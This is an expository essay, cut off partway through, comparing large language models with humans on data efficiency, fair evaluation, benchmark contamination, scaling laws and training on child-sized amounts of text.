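# Data efficiency, completeness and agency: where large language models fall short of human cognition

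## What is being compared, and what makes the comparison fair

Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks trained on a very large collection of text to predict text, then trained further to follow instructions and solve tasks. They write software, answer questions and carry out long jobs on a computer. Researchers routinely compare them with people and often find three differences. People have higher *data efficiency*, meaning they need far less data to reach a given level of skill. Human abilities are also more even, while a model may be far above people in one area and below them in another that people find no harder. This is a difference in *completeness*, the degree to which a system covers the whole range of human cognitive abilities at human level. Finally, people pursue their own goals over years, which is a matter of *agency*, the capacity to pursue goals by choosing actions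 based on their expected effects.

Suppose a company hires someone to handle its invoices. Her data efficiency depends on how many invoices a colleague must walk her through before she can do one alone. Completeness is whether she can do all of the job or only most of it, since it also calls for reading a contract, remembering on Friday what a supplier promised on Monday, and noticing that a colleague is annoyed. She shows agency when, in her third week, she notices that the company always pays one supplier late, decides to find out why, and keeps at it between other duties until the delays stop. These are separate questions because someone who learns quickly may never start anything unasked, and a slow learner may still end up able to do the whole job.

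The gaps are also closing at different rates. Scores on a leading test of agency in unfamiliar games rose from below 1% to 100% between March and November 2026, while language models still train on several orders of magnitude more data than people learn from.

### How a language model is made and run

A model reads and writes *tokens*, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Its *weights* are the adjustable numbers, up to more than a trillion of them, that determine how probable it makes each possible next token. The weights start out random. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage, the model runs over trillions of tokens, and at each position a training program nudges the weights so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, write the quantity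 that pretraining maximises as

$$L(\mathcal{U}) = \sum_{i} \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \dots, u_{i-1}; \Theta)$$

where $u_i$ is the token at position $i$, $k$ is the number of earlier tokens that the model takes into account, and $\Theta$ stands for the weights. Nobody has to label anything by hand, because the text supplies its own answers.

The result continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further on examples of instructions and good responses, and on judgements of which of two answers people prefer. For mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked without a human grader, they add reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each attempt (for example, whether the code compiles or the solution is correct) and returns a reward, and training makes the successful attempts more probable.

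The weights usually stay fixed after training. A user's question, along with any documents or examples, goes into the *context window*, the tokens the model can take in at once. Van Duijn and colleagues liken the window to working memory and the weights to long-term knowledge that only more training can change. A model can still learn a new task from a few examples in the window through *in-context learning*, which does not change the weights.

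A model alone only turns text into more text. To act, it needs a *harness*, the software that feeds it observations, carries out its actions and controls what stays in its memory. To repair a bug, for example, the harness puts the bug report and a list of permitted commands in the context window. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and adds the output to the window, and the model writes the next command. This loop continues until the repair is complete or the budget runs out. The textbook writes this as agentic LLM = LLM + harness, and many disputes about what "AI can do" are about whether a result is due to the model or the harness.

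### Competence and performance

Psychologists who study infants and animals have long faced the problem that a creature may know more than it shows. They therefore distinguish *competence*, what a creature knows or can do, from *performance*, what it shows on a particular occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies this distinction to machines. It comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky. Native speakers of English, for example, sometimes say "swimmed" although they know the right form. Similarly, infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but when experimenters show them a puppet show, they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. They may drop toys only because their hands are clumsy, and the puppet show can reveal what they know because it doesn't require them to use their hands.

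Firestone draws three remedies for unfair comparisons from research on image classifiers. One is to give the machine human limits. Classifiers are known to change their label for a picture after an alteration too slight for a person to see. But when researchers designed alterations to fool networks that processed the picture through a model of the human retina, people who glimpsed the result also mistook a cat for a dog. Another remedy is to give people the machine's limits. A classifier that labels a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle" can't answer "some grey stripes", because it has to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from the same list, they agreed with the classifier more often than chance would predict.

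The last way to make a comparison fair is to fit the task to each party, as experimenters do when they reward rats with water and adults with money. For example, people abruptly fail to recognise an object from a cropped patch once the patch shrinks below a critical size. Networks fail just as abruptly when the patches are derived from experiments on networks, as one team found. Earlier tests had used patches derived from experiments on people, and the networks' performance seemed to decline gradually, which looked like a deep difference in how the two see.

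Hu and Frank (2024) applied the idea to LLMs in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. An auxiliary task demand is a challenge in a test that is unrelated to the ability being tested. They gave 13 openly available models, with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, the same material in a more and a less demanding format. For grammar, the demanding format asked in words which of two sentences was more correct, one ending in "that chair" and the other in "that chairs". In the easier format, they checked which sentence the model made more probable. For reasoning, models had to write out an answer in the demanding format, while in the easier one the researchers compared the models' probabilities for a fixed set of answers. In one puzzle, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting price for the coat is $3, but the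 right one is $1.50.

The less demanding format generally gave better results, and its advantage shrank as models grew. This trend was statistically significant for analogies, word prediction and grammar, but not for puzzles like the one about the coat, where larger models strongly favoured the tempting answer. One family of models, Pythia, mostly showed little trend. Hu and Frank also followed a single model through its training and found that the easier format revealed its abilities earlier. So a small model could do badly on a demanding grammar test even though it had learned the grammar.

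The models were small by 2026 standards and had not been trained to follow instructions, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about today's frontier models. The design is still useful, because when the same system gets the same problem in two formats, the difference in score comes from the format.

### Four conditions of a fair comparison

People and models should get the same instructions and tools. In 2022 Lakretz and colleagues reported that people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with nested clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen later put a few examples in the models' context window, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) treat the episode as a warning in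 *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*.

Tools can also make human scores harder to interpret. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents, let its human participants use an AI coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.8 and compared their work with that of an agent running the same model. Neither side was consistently ahead. The conditions match closely, and many professionals work this way, but the human score measures a person and a model together, so it cannot show what people can do on their own.

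*AppSci-Bench* had two participants per task, and with so few people it matters who they are. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of the length of task that models can complete without writing out their reasoning, recruited people through its authors' professional networks. Its records contain 733 attempts at problems and 31 participation records, but no count of distinct people, because its two data sources shared no common identifier. This sample may be good enough for estimating how long a problem takes someone who can solve it, but it is a weak basis for any claim about "human level".

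Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, argue that the phrase means little until someone says which humans. Baselines often come from whoever is easy to get: graduate students, collaborators, crowd workers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, specialists average about 70%. A randomly chosen adult would presumably do far worse, so a model scoring 60% could be below human level and above it at once. Their remedy is to place each test item on a scale according to the share $p$ of the world's population that would get it right:

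$$L = -\log_B p$$

With a base $B$ of 10, an item that one person in ten can solve is at level 1, and an item that one in a hundred can solve is at level 2.

Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world, so Romero and colleagues have language models estimate $p$ from the scores of narrower groups. They checked the method by predicting the results of all test-takers from those of a subgroup. On one set of reasoning items, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. On TIMSS, an international school test in mathematics and science, the error was 12 to 16 points, and the estimates correlated less closely with the true results (roughly 0.5 to 0.7) than the unadjusted subgroup scores did (about 0.83). The paper's case that narrow samples are a problem is more convincing than its method of correcting for them.

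*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models, calls for developers to state how many people took the test, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

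The training data must also not contain the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) checked four public base models, which have had only pretraining, by giving them a test question and letting them continue past the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next questions in the same test with their answers, in one case including a typo from the original. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, with the reference solutions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. Counting every leaked item as wrong cut ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first of the four to last. This penalty is harsh, since a model may well be able to solve a problem it has also memorised. But the method counts only complete, exact matches, so it misses reworded copies.

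Contamination affects the tests that developers advertise. SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs from public code, was a standard measure of programming skill until OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would stop reporting results on it. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Anthropic excludes SWE-bench Verified items that show signs of memorisation. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) gave models only an item's identifier and a few fragments of the problem description. Every model tested showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the items and could recall concrete parts of the solution or the tests on more than 18%.

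Scores on SWE-bench Pro, a successor built to limit contamination, give a rough idea of how much such leaks inflate results. Leading models scored roughly 23% on it at its release, against more than 70% for comparable models on the older test. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical work, calls the contrast striking but concedes that the newer tasks are longer and harder by design. Small changes to familiar tasks give a cleaner estimate. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested models on 89 programming tasks in original and modified form. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%, substantial losses that still left both models with most of their original scores.

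Last, a result about "LLMs" should specify whether they were tested alone or with tools, because tools can change the result. For example, Webb and colleagues found in 2023 that LLMs matched or beat the average person on letter puzzles (if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?). Lewis and Mitchell found that scores fell when they scrambled the alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked a general capacity for analogy. Webb's group replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in a list, which models of the time could not do reliably without a tool such as a Python interpreter, whereas people can look back at the printed alphabet.

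Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together and the parts may not be separable. They admit the awkward consequence that the same model counts as more intelligent when someone improves its harness, as though a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. For example, van Duijn and colleagues describe how added reasoning and verification steps turned failed coordination in the card game Hanabi into reasonable play. The harness also affects scores on ARC-AGI-3, which tests systems on unfamiliar games.

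### Excusing too little and excusing too much

Millière and Rathkopf think that researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance unevenly. Critics ask whether a model that succeeded did so for the wrong reasons, but they seldom ask whether a model that failed might still have the competence. The two philosophers call this *anthropocentric bias* and describe two forms of it.

*Auxiliary oversight* is the assumption that failure always shows a missing ability. A model may instead fail because of task demands or too little computation. If it must answer at once, it may fail a problem that it can solve by writing out intermediate steps, just as a student may need paper to do a sum. Interference can also cause failure. Small networks trained on clock arithmetic, for example, can already contain a correct general procedure while memorised answers still interfere with it.

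*Mechanistic chauvinism* is the assumption that a model lacks the real ability if it matches people by other means. For example, a model that adds by a general procedure would be competent at addition even if no human adds that way, unlike one that only looks up memorised sums and so fails on any sum outside its table.

The argument for holding LLMs to the human standard is that humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language, and that LLMs learn from human text. Millière and Rathkopf accept human abilities as the place to start looking, but they refuse to make human implementation part of the definition of an ability, because then no machine could have the ability whatever the evidence, and the question would no longer be empirical.

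The human standard itself tends to be set too high. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the word "anthropofabulation" for scoring other minds against an exaggerated picture of human competence. With grammar, for example, *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out that it is easy to dismiss people's slips as mere performance errors while expecting near-perfect accuracy from a network. The simplest protection is to test people on the same items and count their slips.

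But if we use these arguments to blame every failure on some auxiliary factor, no test could count against a model. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, note that a claim about performance limits needs independent support, or it merely protects a favoured theory from bad results. They add that researchers rarely provide such support, even for people. In practice, such a claim should be testable. If the format caused the failure, a better format should fix it, as adding a few examples did for the nested sentences.

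Sometimes a gap remains even after researchers make the comparison fairer. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers do not learn to speak, but that might only reflect the shape of their vocal tract. So researchers had a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, grow up in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax, which made the vocal tract a much weaker explanation. Firestone gives a similar example from 2018, involving image classifiers rather than language models. The networks could not learn to judge whether two shapes were the same or different. Limited visual acuity did not explain the failure, people and networks had the same two answers to choose from, and even ducklings manage similar tasks. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million.

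## Data efficiency: what it means and how large the gap is

The same-or-different puzzle is a comparison of data efficiency. Researchers have to hold the level of skill fixed in such comparisons, because most learners improve with more data. The number of examples a learner saw means little unless we also know what it could do after seeing them.

### Two learning curves

A learning curve plots a learner's skill against the data it has had. To compare two learners, draw a horizontal line across both curves at the skill level of interest. If learner $A$ reaches level $s$ after $D_A(s)$ examples and learner $B$ after $D_B(s)$, then $B$ is

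$$\frac{D_A(s)}{D_B(s)}$$

times as data-efficient as $A$ at that level.

The usual measure of a language model's skill is *loss*, the average of $-\log P$ over the tokens that come next in text the model has not seen. Lower is better. A loss of 4.73 is about as uncertain as a random choice among 114 tokens, and a loss of 3.05 as a choice among 21. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reports that nanochat, a small open-source language model, had a loss of 4.73 after training on 100 million tokens, 3.37 after 400 million, 3.05 after a billion and 2.89 after two billion. A group of eight other models, trained many times over on the same 100 million tokens, also reached 3.05, which made the group ten times as data-efficient as nanochat at that loss.

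Nanochat's loss falls by only 0.08 between 1 billion and 1.4 billion tokens, so a slight improvement in loss corresponds to a large saving in data.

Data efficiency is different from action efficiency, which is how few actions a learner needs in an unfamiliar environment, such as a new game. It is also different from compute efficiency. Training takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations for a model with $N$ weights that reads $D$ tokens, counting repeats. The eight models each read their text 32 times, which reduced the amount of data they needed but increased the compute.

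Energy efficiency is separate from data efficiency. Popescu-Belis (2026), in *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*, observes that training an LLM takes gigawatt-hours, while a brain uses less than one kilowatt-hour a day. Over 18 years, a brain uses up to 6.6 megawatt-hours, so a training run of one gigawatt-hour uses about 150 times as much energy, and larger runs use more. The paper puts the difference at a factor of a million even after allowing for the length of training, but that is the ratio between one gigawatt-hour and a single day of a brain's energy use.

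### Chollet's definition of intelligence

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalise in those tasks. Chollet argues that skill alone proves little, because a developer can produce as much of it as they like by building in the answers or supplying enough training data. For example, a chess program that can beat every human may be unable to learn draughts.

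Without its weights for how much each task matters and how likely each course of training is, his formula comes down to

$$\text{intelligence} \;\propto\; \operatorname*{average}_{T} \; \frac{GD_T}{P_T + E_T}$$

where $T$ runs over the tasks. $P_T$ (priors) is how much of the solution the learner had before it started. $E_T$ (experience) is the relevant information it picked up while learning. $GD_T$ (generalisation difficulty) is how far the full solution goes beyond what would have been enough for the training situations. Take someone learning to drive. Knowing from childhood that cars cannot stop dead belongs to $P$, the lessons supply $E$, and $GD$ is high if the test is on icy mountain roads and all the lessons were in town.

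Chollet measures these quantities by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the required output, and no general method can compute that length. So nobody can calculate the score of a person or a language model. The formula is more useful as a guide to what a fair count has to include. Its denominator includes both priors and experience, so a count of training data alone is incomplete. Experience includes only information that is relevant and new to the learner, so a long, repetitive stream of data may add very little.

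### Counting the words

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel made a simple comparison between the number of words a person encounters by age 18 and the amount of data used to train frontier models. If a person hears and reads 2,000 words an hour for 16 waking hours a day, they encounter about 210 million words over 18 years, or about 105,000 waking hours. Patel puts the training data of frontier models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. With the human total rounded to 200 million words, the ratio of tokens to words is 100,000 for a model trained on 20 trillion tokens and a million for one trained on 200 trillion.

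These two ratios divide tokens by words, which inflates them a little. At three quarters of a word per token, 210 million words are 280 million tokens, and the ratios fall to about 70,000 and 700,000.

The rate of 2,000 words an hour is on the high side. It comes to almost a million words a month, which the psychologist Michael Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, treats as a soft upper bound on the speech around a child. Reading two or three books a week can bring a 20-year-old to 400 million words. Children in homes with little talk hear about a tenth as much speech, and without reading they would reach only about 30 million words by age 20.

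| Learner | Tokens of language |
|---|---|
| Person aged 20, little speech around them, no reading | 40 million |
| Person aged 18, 2,000 words an hour | 280 million |
| Person aged 20, much speech around them, keen reader | 530 million |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 300 billion |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind, 2022) | 1.4 trillion |
| Trinity Large (Arcee, 2026) | 17 trillion |

The last figure comes from the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). Even the smallest model in the same family, with 6 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images on top of its predecessor's training data, according to the developer's report, quoted in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026). These published figures are all near the bottom of Patel's range, and he gives no source for the hundreds of trillions at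 the top.

Trinity Large was therefore trained on between 32,000 and 425,000 times as much language as a person has encountered by age 20. Frank's own estimate in 2023, which compared people with GPT-3 and Chinchilla, was 1,000 to 100,000 times. The ratio has risen since then because training sets have grown.

The gap can also be expressed in years. *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, estimates that a human would take 92,000 years to learn language at ChatGPT's rate. That is consistent with hearing a training set of about 1.1 trillion words at a million words a month. At the same pace, hearing Trinity's training set would take more than a million years.

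All these ratios compare total input, but models and people did not reach the same level. A model that has read 17 trillion tokens can discuss Finnish contract law, Python libraries and medieval poetry, which is more than any person knows. Some of its reading went into breadth that nobody expects of an 18-year-old. Frank argues that breadth can't explain the whole gap, because language models trained on human-like amounts of text could at best produce incoherent continuations. He wrote that in 2023, and later models trained on child-sized data have done better. He also warns that researchers give children simple tasks with plenty of help and give models hard reasoning problems. He still expects a gap to remain, since adults pass most of the tests set for LLMs after reading far less.

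Breadth of knowledge matters less when people and machines learn the same skill. Patel's example is driving, which a teenager learns in about 20 hours. Even counting 16 years of prior physical experience, he estimates that the teenager needs three to four orders of magnitude less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed. This comparison is closer to one of equal skill, although self-driving systems are not language models.

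### Did evolution do the pretraining?

One objection is that it is unfair to count only what a person takes in after birth, because billions of years of evolution have already done the equivalent of pretraining, whereas a new network starts from random numbers. Chollet's $P$ term accounts for this difference.

Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold the result. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2% codes for proteins. Three gigabytes is the genome's size as a text file with one byte per letter, but it contains less information than that. With four possible bases, each of the roughly 3 billion base pairs needs only two bits, or about 750 megabytes in total. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, over 2,500 times as much. The smaller figure strengthens Patel's case. Evolution cannot have passed down anything like a trained set of weights,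 and most of what the brain's connections encode must come from experience.

A small genome can still carry a very good way of learning. Patel accepts this and suggests that evolution found the right settings and the right *loss functions*, the quantities that a learner tries to reduce. Frank mentions proposals that infants are born with some basic knowledge of objects, agents and events, or with patterns of brain connections that make such knowledge quick to acquire. None of this would take terabytes to encode. The code for training a language model is tiny compared with the weights it produces, and experiments with limited text have shown that changing one number in that code can halve the data needed.

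The objection may well be right about where human efficiency comes from, but the gap remains. If evolution produced a better learning method, people have it and developers have yet to find it.

Patel adds that the gap remains after pretraining, when the model has presumably caught up with whatever evolution gave humans. An educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred professors, but AI developers hire at least hundreds of experts per skill to write example answers and marking schemes, including specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files. A student may do a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in reinforcement learning makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task. In-context learning is a partial exception, because a handful of examples is sometimes enough.

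### What children see and hear

Children also learn from sight, sound, touch and movement, and a word count leaves all of that out. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has tried to put a number on sight, in a calculation that Kiến Thức, a Vietnamese news outlet, reports. A typical LLM trains on 20 trillion tokens of about 3 bytes each, which is 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and visual information reaches the brain at about 2 megabytes a second:

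$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2\ \text{MB} \approx 115\ \text{TB}$$

The news report rounds this to nearly 100 terabytes. By either figure, a four-year-old has taken in more data than the model. LeCun uses the comparison to argue that text alone will not produce human-like intelligence and that AI systems need to learn how the physical world works. But it also suggests that humans seem more data-efficient than models because most of the data humans take in is not counted.

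Bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn, though. By this method, an hour spent looking at a ceiling counts as 7.2 gigabytes, more than four times all the language a keen reader takes in by the age of 20. Most of that hour would add nothing to Chollet's $E$. Patel's own estimate is that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens of sensory and language data combined by adulthood. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens would have received roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much. Neither number is well supported, because nobody knows how to convert an hour of seeing into tokens of text.

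People born blind are better evidence. They receive none of LeCun's 115 terabytes, but Patel points out that they have the same general intelligence as everyone else. If the volume of visual data explained how people learn so much from so few words, blind people should need far more words. Patel says deaf people also have the same general intelligence, and that those who rely on signing and reading take in far less language than his 200 million tokens. He gives no figures for this, and a deaf child of signing parents may see a great deal of language.

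The reply shows that no single sense is essential, but not that a mind could do without all of them. A blind child still handles objects, hears where voices come from, moves around and gets answers to questions. Frank lists both sensory experience and social interaction among his candidate explanations for human efficiency, and notes that adults often simplify what they say to a child, who takes part in the exchange. An LLM in pretraining reads text out of context and cannot ask questions. A modest amount of the right experience may account for most of human efficiency, in which case the total in terabytes would be irrelevant.

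### Would a larger model need less data?

Larger models learn more from each token. A human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and Patel guesses that frontier models have about 5 trillion weights. If a synapse corresponds to a weight, the data efficiency gap might close once models are ten or a hundred times larger.

*Scaling laws* allow a rough check. These are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict a model's loss from its size and its data. The best known comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann and colleagues, and takes its name from Chinchilla, the model they trained with it:

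$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. (This $E$ is unrelated to Chollet's.) The second term is the penalty for the model's limited size, and the third is the penalty for its limited training data.

Start from a model that makes the best use of its compute. Since compute is about $6ND$, a fixed budget means that making the model 1% larger costs 1% of the tokens. At the best split, a small shift in either direction gains exactly as much from one penalty as it loses from the other, which requires

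$$\alpha \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The size penalty is therefore $\beta/\alpha$ times the data penalty. Now let $N$ go to infinity. The size penalty vanishes, and the data penalty can grow by the same amount without changing the loss. The smaller quantity of data $D'$ that now gives the same loss satisfies

$$\frac{B}{D'^{\beta}} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

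With the published values, $\alpha = 0.3392$ and $\beta = 0.2849$, this is about 8.5. An infinitely large model would still need more than a tenth of the data. $A$, $B$ and $E$ have dropped out, so the answer is the same for every compute budget. Enlarging the model only twentyfold, from 5 trillion weights to 100 trillion, would cut the data needed by a factor of about 4.5.

The published constants are not quite right. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original runs from the coloured dots in a figure, refitted the law, and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their exponents, 0.3478 and 0.3658, lower the factor to 7.1. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which uses a different text dataset and sets both exponents to 0.353, also gives 7.1. A 2026 fit with quite different exponents, 0.283 and 0.435,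 brings the factor back up to 8.5, so Patel's "factor of ~10" is about right.

The factor depends more on the starting model than on the constants. Developers often train a small model on far more text than the best split calls for, because a small model is cheaper to run. A model with 10 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens has a large size penalty to remove, so the law gives a factor of about 50 with the published constants and 100 with the corrected ones. Both are far too small to account for a ratio of at least 32,000.

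Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve. For models trained in the way the law describes, the arithmetic supports him. But Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the law to one kind of network, trained in one standard way, with at most about 16 billion weights. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the law describes the original runs well but predicts poorly for runs with much more compute than those used to fit it. Patel's argument extrapolates further still, to infinity. The law also describes training on fresh text throughout, so more data always means more training steps, and $D$ stands for both. The formula therefore can't show how much a learner could get out of the same text by studying it longer or differently.

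### Training with little text and much compute

Several groups have tested that directly. Their motive is practical, since pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year while the supply of web text grows by about 3%. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited the training data to 200 million tokens of web text, close to the amount of language in a childhood, and set no limit on compute.

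The ordinary approach is to repeat the text and enlarge the model, and it soon failed. The models *overfitted*, meaning that they learned the training text too closely and got worse on new text. A model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. The remedy was weight decay, a steady pull on the weights towards zero, at up to 30 times its usual strength. With that change larger models did better again, and their loss followed

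$$L = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43$$

with $N$ in billions. The exponent on model size is 1.02, against 0.34 in the Chinchilla law. So a single setting was enough to change the formula on which the argument about larger models depends.

Kim and colleagues then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, a method called *ensembling*. The best single model did as well as the ordinary approach would with 2.09 times as much data. Five models together did as well as it would with 3.75 times as much, and extrapolating to infinitely many infinitely large models gives 5.17 times. Users don't have to run the whole ensemble to get most of the improvement, because a small model trained on text written by eight models of its own size kept 83% of it.

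They also report a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency for further training in mathematics. Eight copies of a Llama model with 3 billion weights, each trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, together averaged 40.6% on three tests, while one copy trained on all 73 billion tokens got 39.2%. Some of the gain is probably due to better settings that would have helped the larger run too, because the researchers tuned the training on the small set and kept the original settings for the large one. Changing only the batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates, raised the small-data score from 30.6% to 34.5%.

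*q0* reports the largest gain for training from scratch. Mandal and colleagues trained models of 1.8 billion weights on 100 million tokens. They repeatedly raised and lowered the *learning rate*, the size of each adjustment to the weights, and saved a copy of the model at each low point, which produced many different models from a few training runs. Each new copy learned partly from the predictions of the one before it, and they used a small set of unseen text to set each copy's share of the final average. After 960 passes in total, the combined model matched what nanochat would reach with 12.9 times the data. On three question-answering tests, the average gain was 16.

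Much of this gain comes from simpler methods. After a single ordinary pass through its data, the *q0* model already matched nanochat trained on 2.3 times as much, and after four passes it matched nanochat trained on about 4 times as much. An eight-model ensemble without the new techniques raised the figure to 10. Kim and colleagues measured their 5.17 against a tuned baseline that already repeated its text, so it is not directly comparable with the *q0* result. The best *q0* system was also still weak in absolute terms, correctly answering 49% of ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions on which guessing gets about a quarter.

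Another approach is to generate more text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), most of the same Stanford group had a second model rewrite each of their documents 32 times. Training on a mix of the rewrites and the originals worked as well as having 1.48 times the data. Joining all the versions of a document into one long text raised this figure to 1.64, and inserting written reasoning between the parts of a document raised it to 1.80. But the model that generated the text, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, had been trained on far more than the 200 million tokens in the experiment. The researchers give reasons to think that the gains would survive if that model were trained only on the same 200 million tokens, but they did not test this because it would have cost too much.

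Text without natural language has done worse. Some earlier studies had reported gains from training first on artificial patterns, such as the output of cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change by simple rules. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) found that this can help when added to a small amount of natural text. But when total compute was fixed, it never beat training only on natural language, even when that meant repeating the same 100 million tokens many times.

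Researchers disagree about whether any of these gains would hold at the scale of a frontier model. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens and extrapolate that their advantage stays roughly constant as data grows. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, are less hopeful about repetition and paraphrase. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million weights and estimated how much fresh text a repeated or reworded token is worth. The benefit levels off however long training continues. In their fit for repetition, $D$ tokens of real text are worth at most $D(1 + R^*)$ fresh tokens, where $R^*$ is about 4 for a model with 600 million weights and 20 tokens per weight. For a trillion weights at the same ratio, the formula gives an $R^*$ of about 0.2, though this is far outside the range they tested.

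The two groups studied different methods, and ensembles might keep an advantage that repetition loses. Even so, a factor of 10 or 16, found where text was scarcest, reduces a gap of four or five orders of magnitude by about one.

### Why wasteful training can still pay

The gap matters less to a business than its size suggests. Patel asks the reader to imagine a person who had to read every public repository on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay for that education, because it would take up much of the person's life and they could then work on only one project at a time. An AI developer can train a model on the same code in a data centre and then use that model in billions of sessions. If training costs a billion dollars and the model handles ten billion sessions, training adds ten cents to the cost of each session.

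This works best for tasks that many customers share and that developers can foresee. Patel thinks much white-collar work is like that, and that developers can cover it by buying enough expert examples and building enough practice tasks. He is less sure about jobs that bring unfamiliar problems every day, such as software engineering, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than when he wrote. By his account, the AI companies plan to handle the harder jobs by automating AI research first and leaving the automated researchers to solve data efficiency.

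The calculation also changes when only one customer needs the knowledge. A clerk who finds out why her company always pays a certain supplier late has learned something of no use to any other company. A model that learned the same thing could not spread the cost over billions of sessions, and it might have only a handful of late invoices to learn from.

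## Language models trained on as much language as a child hears

Researchers can also use learning curves to compare skill at a fixed amount of data, by training a model on about as much language as a child hears and measuring how skilled it becomes. They then don't have to estimate how much of a frontier model's training data went into specialist knowledge, such as Finnish contract law. They can also control all the language a model learns from, which would not be permitted with a child, and compare copies trained on different texts.

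A fair comparison with a child would train a language model on tens of millions of words. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, cite evidence that children process syntax much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. Michael Frank estimates that children produce their first intelligible sentences earlier, after 10 to 30 million. Wilkins (2026), in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*, reported his figure in August on the news site Futurism, drawing on interviews that Frank and others had given to *MIT Technology Review* rather than on a new study. Frank also said that GPT-2, a model design that OpenAI published in 2019, becomes "a nonsense generator" when trained on 30 million words. Researchers have run very similar experiments.

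### The BabyLM challenge

Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues announced the BabyLM competition in *Call for Papers* (January 2023). Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words (the Strict track) or 10 million (Strict-Small), and the organisers score every model on the same tests. Engineers hope to find cheaper ways to train models, while linguists want models whose training they can control.

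The organisers supply a corpus, but entrants may use their own text instead, within the limit. The larger version of the corpus contains 28 million words of conversation with children, 26 million from children's stories, 22 million from film subtitles, 15 million from Wikipedia in simple English, and 8 million from adult dialogue (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

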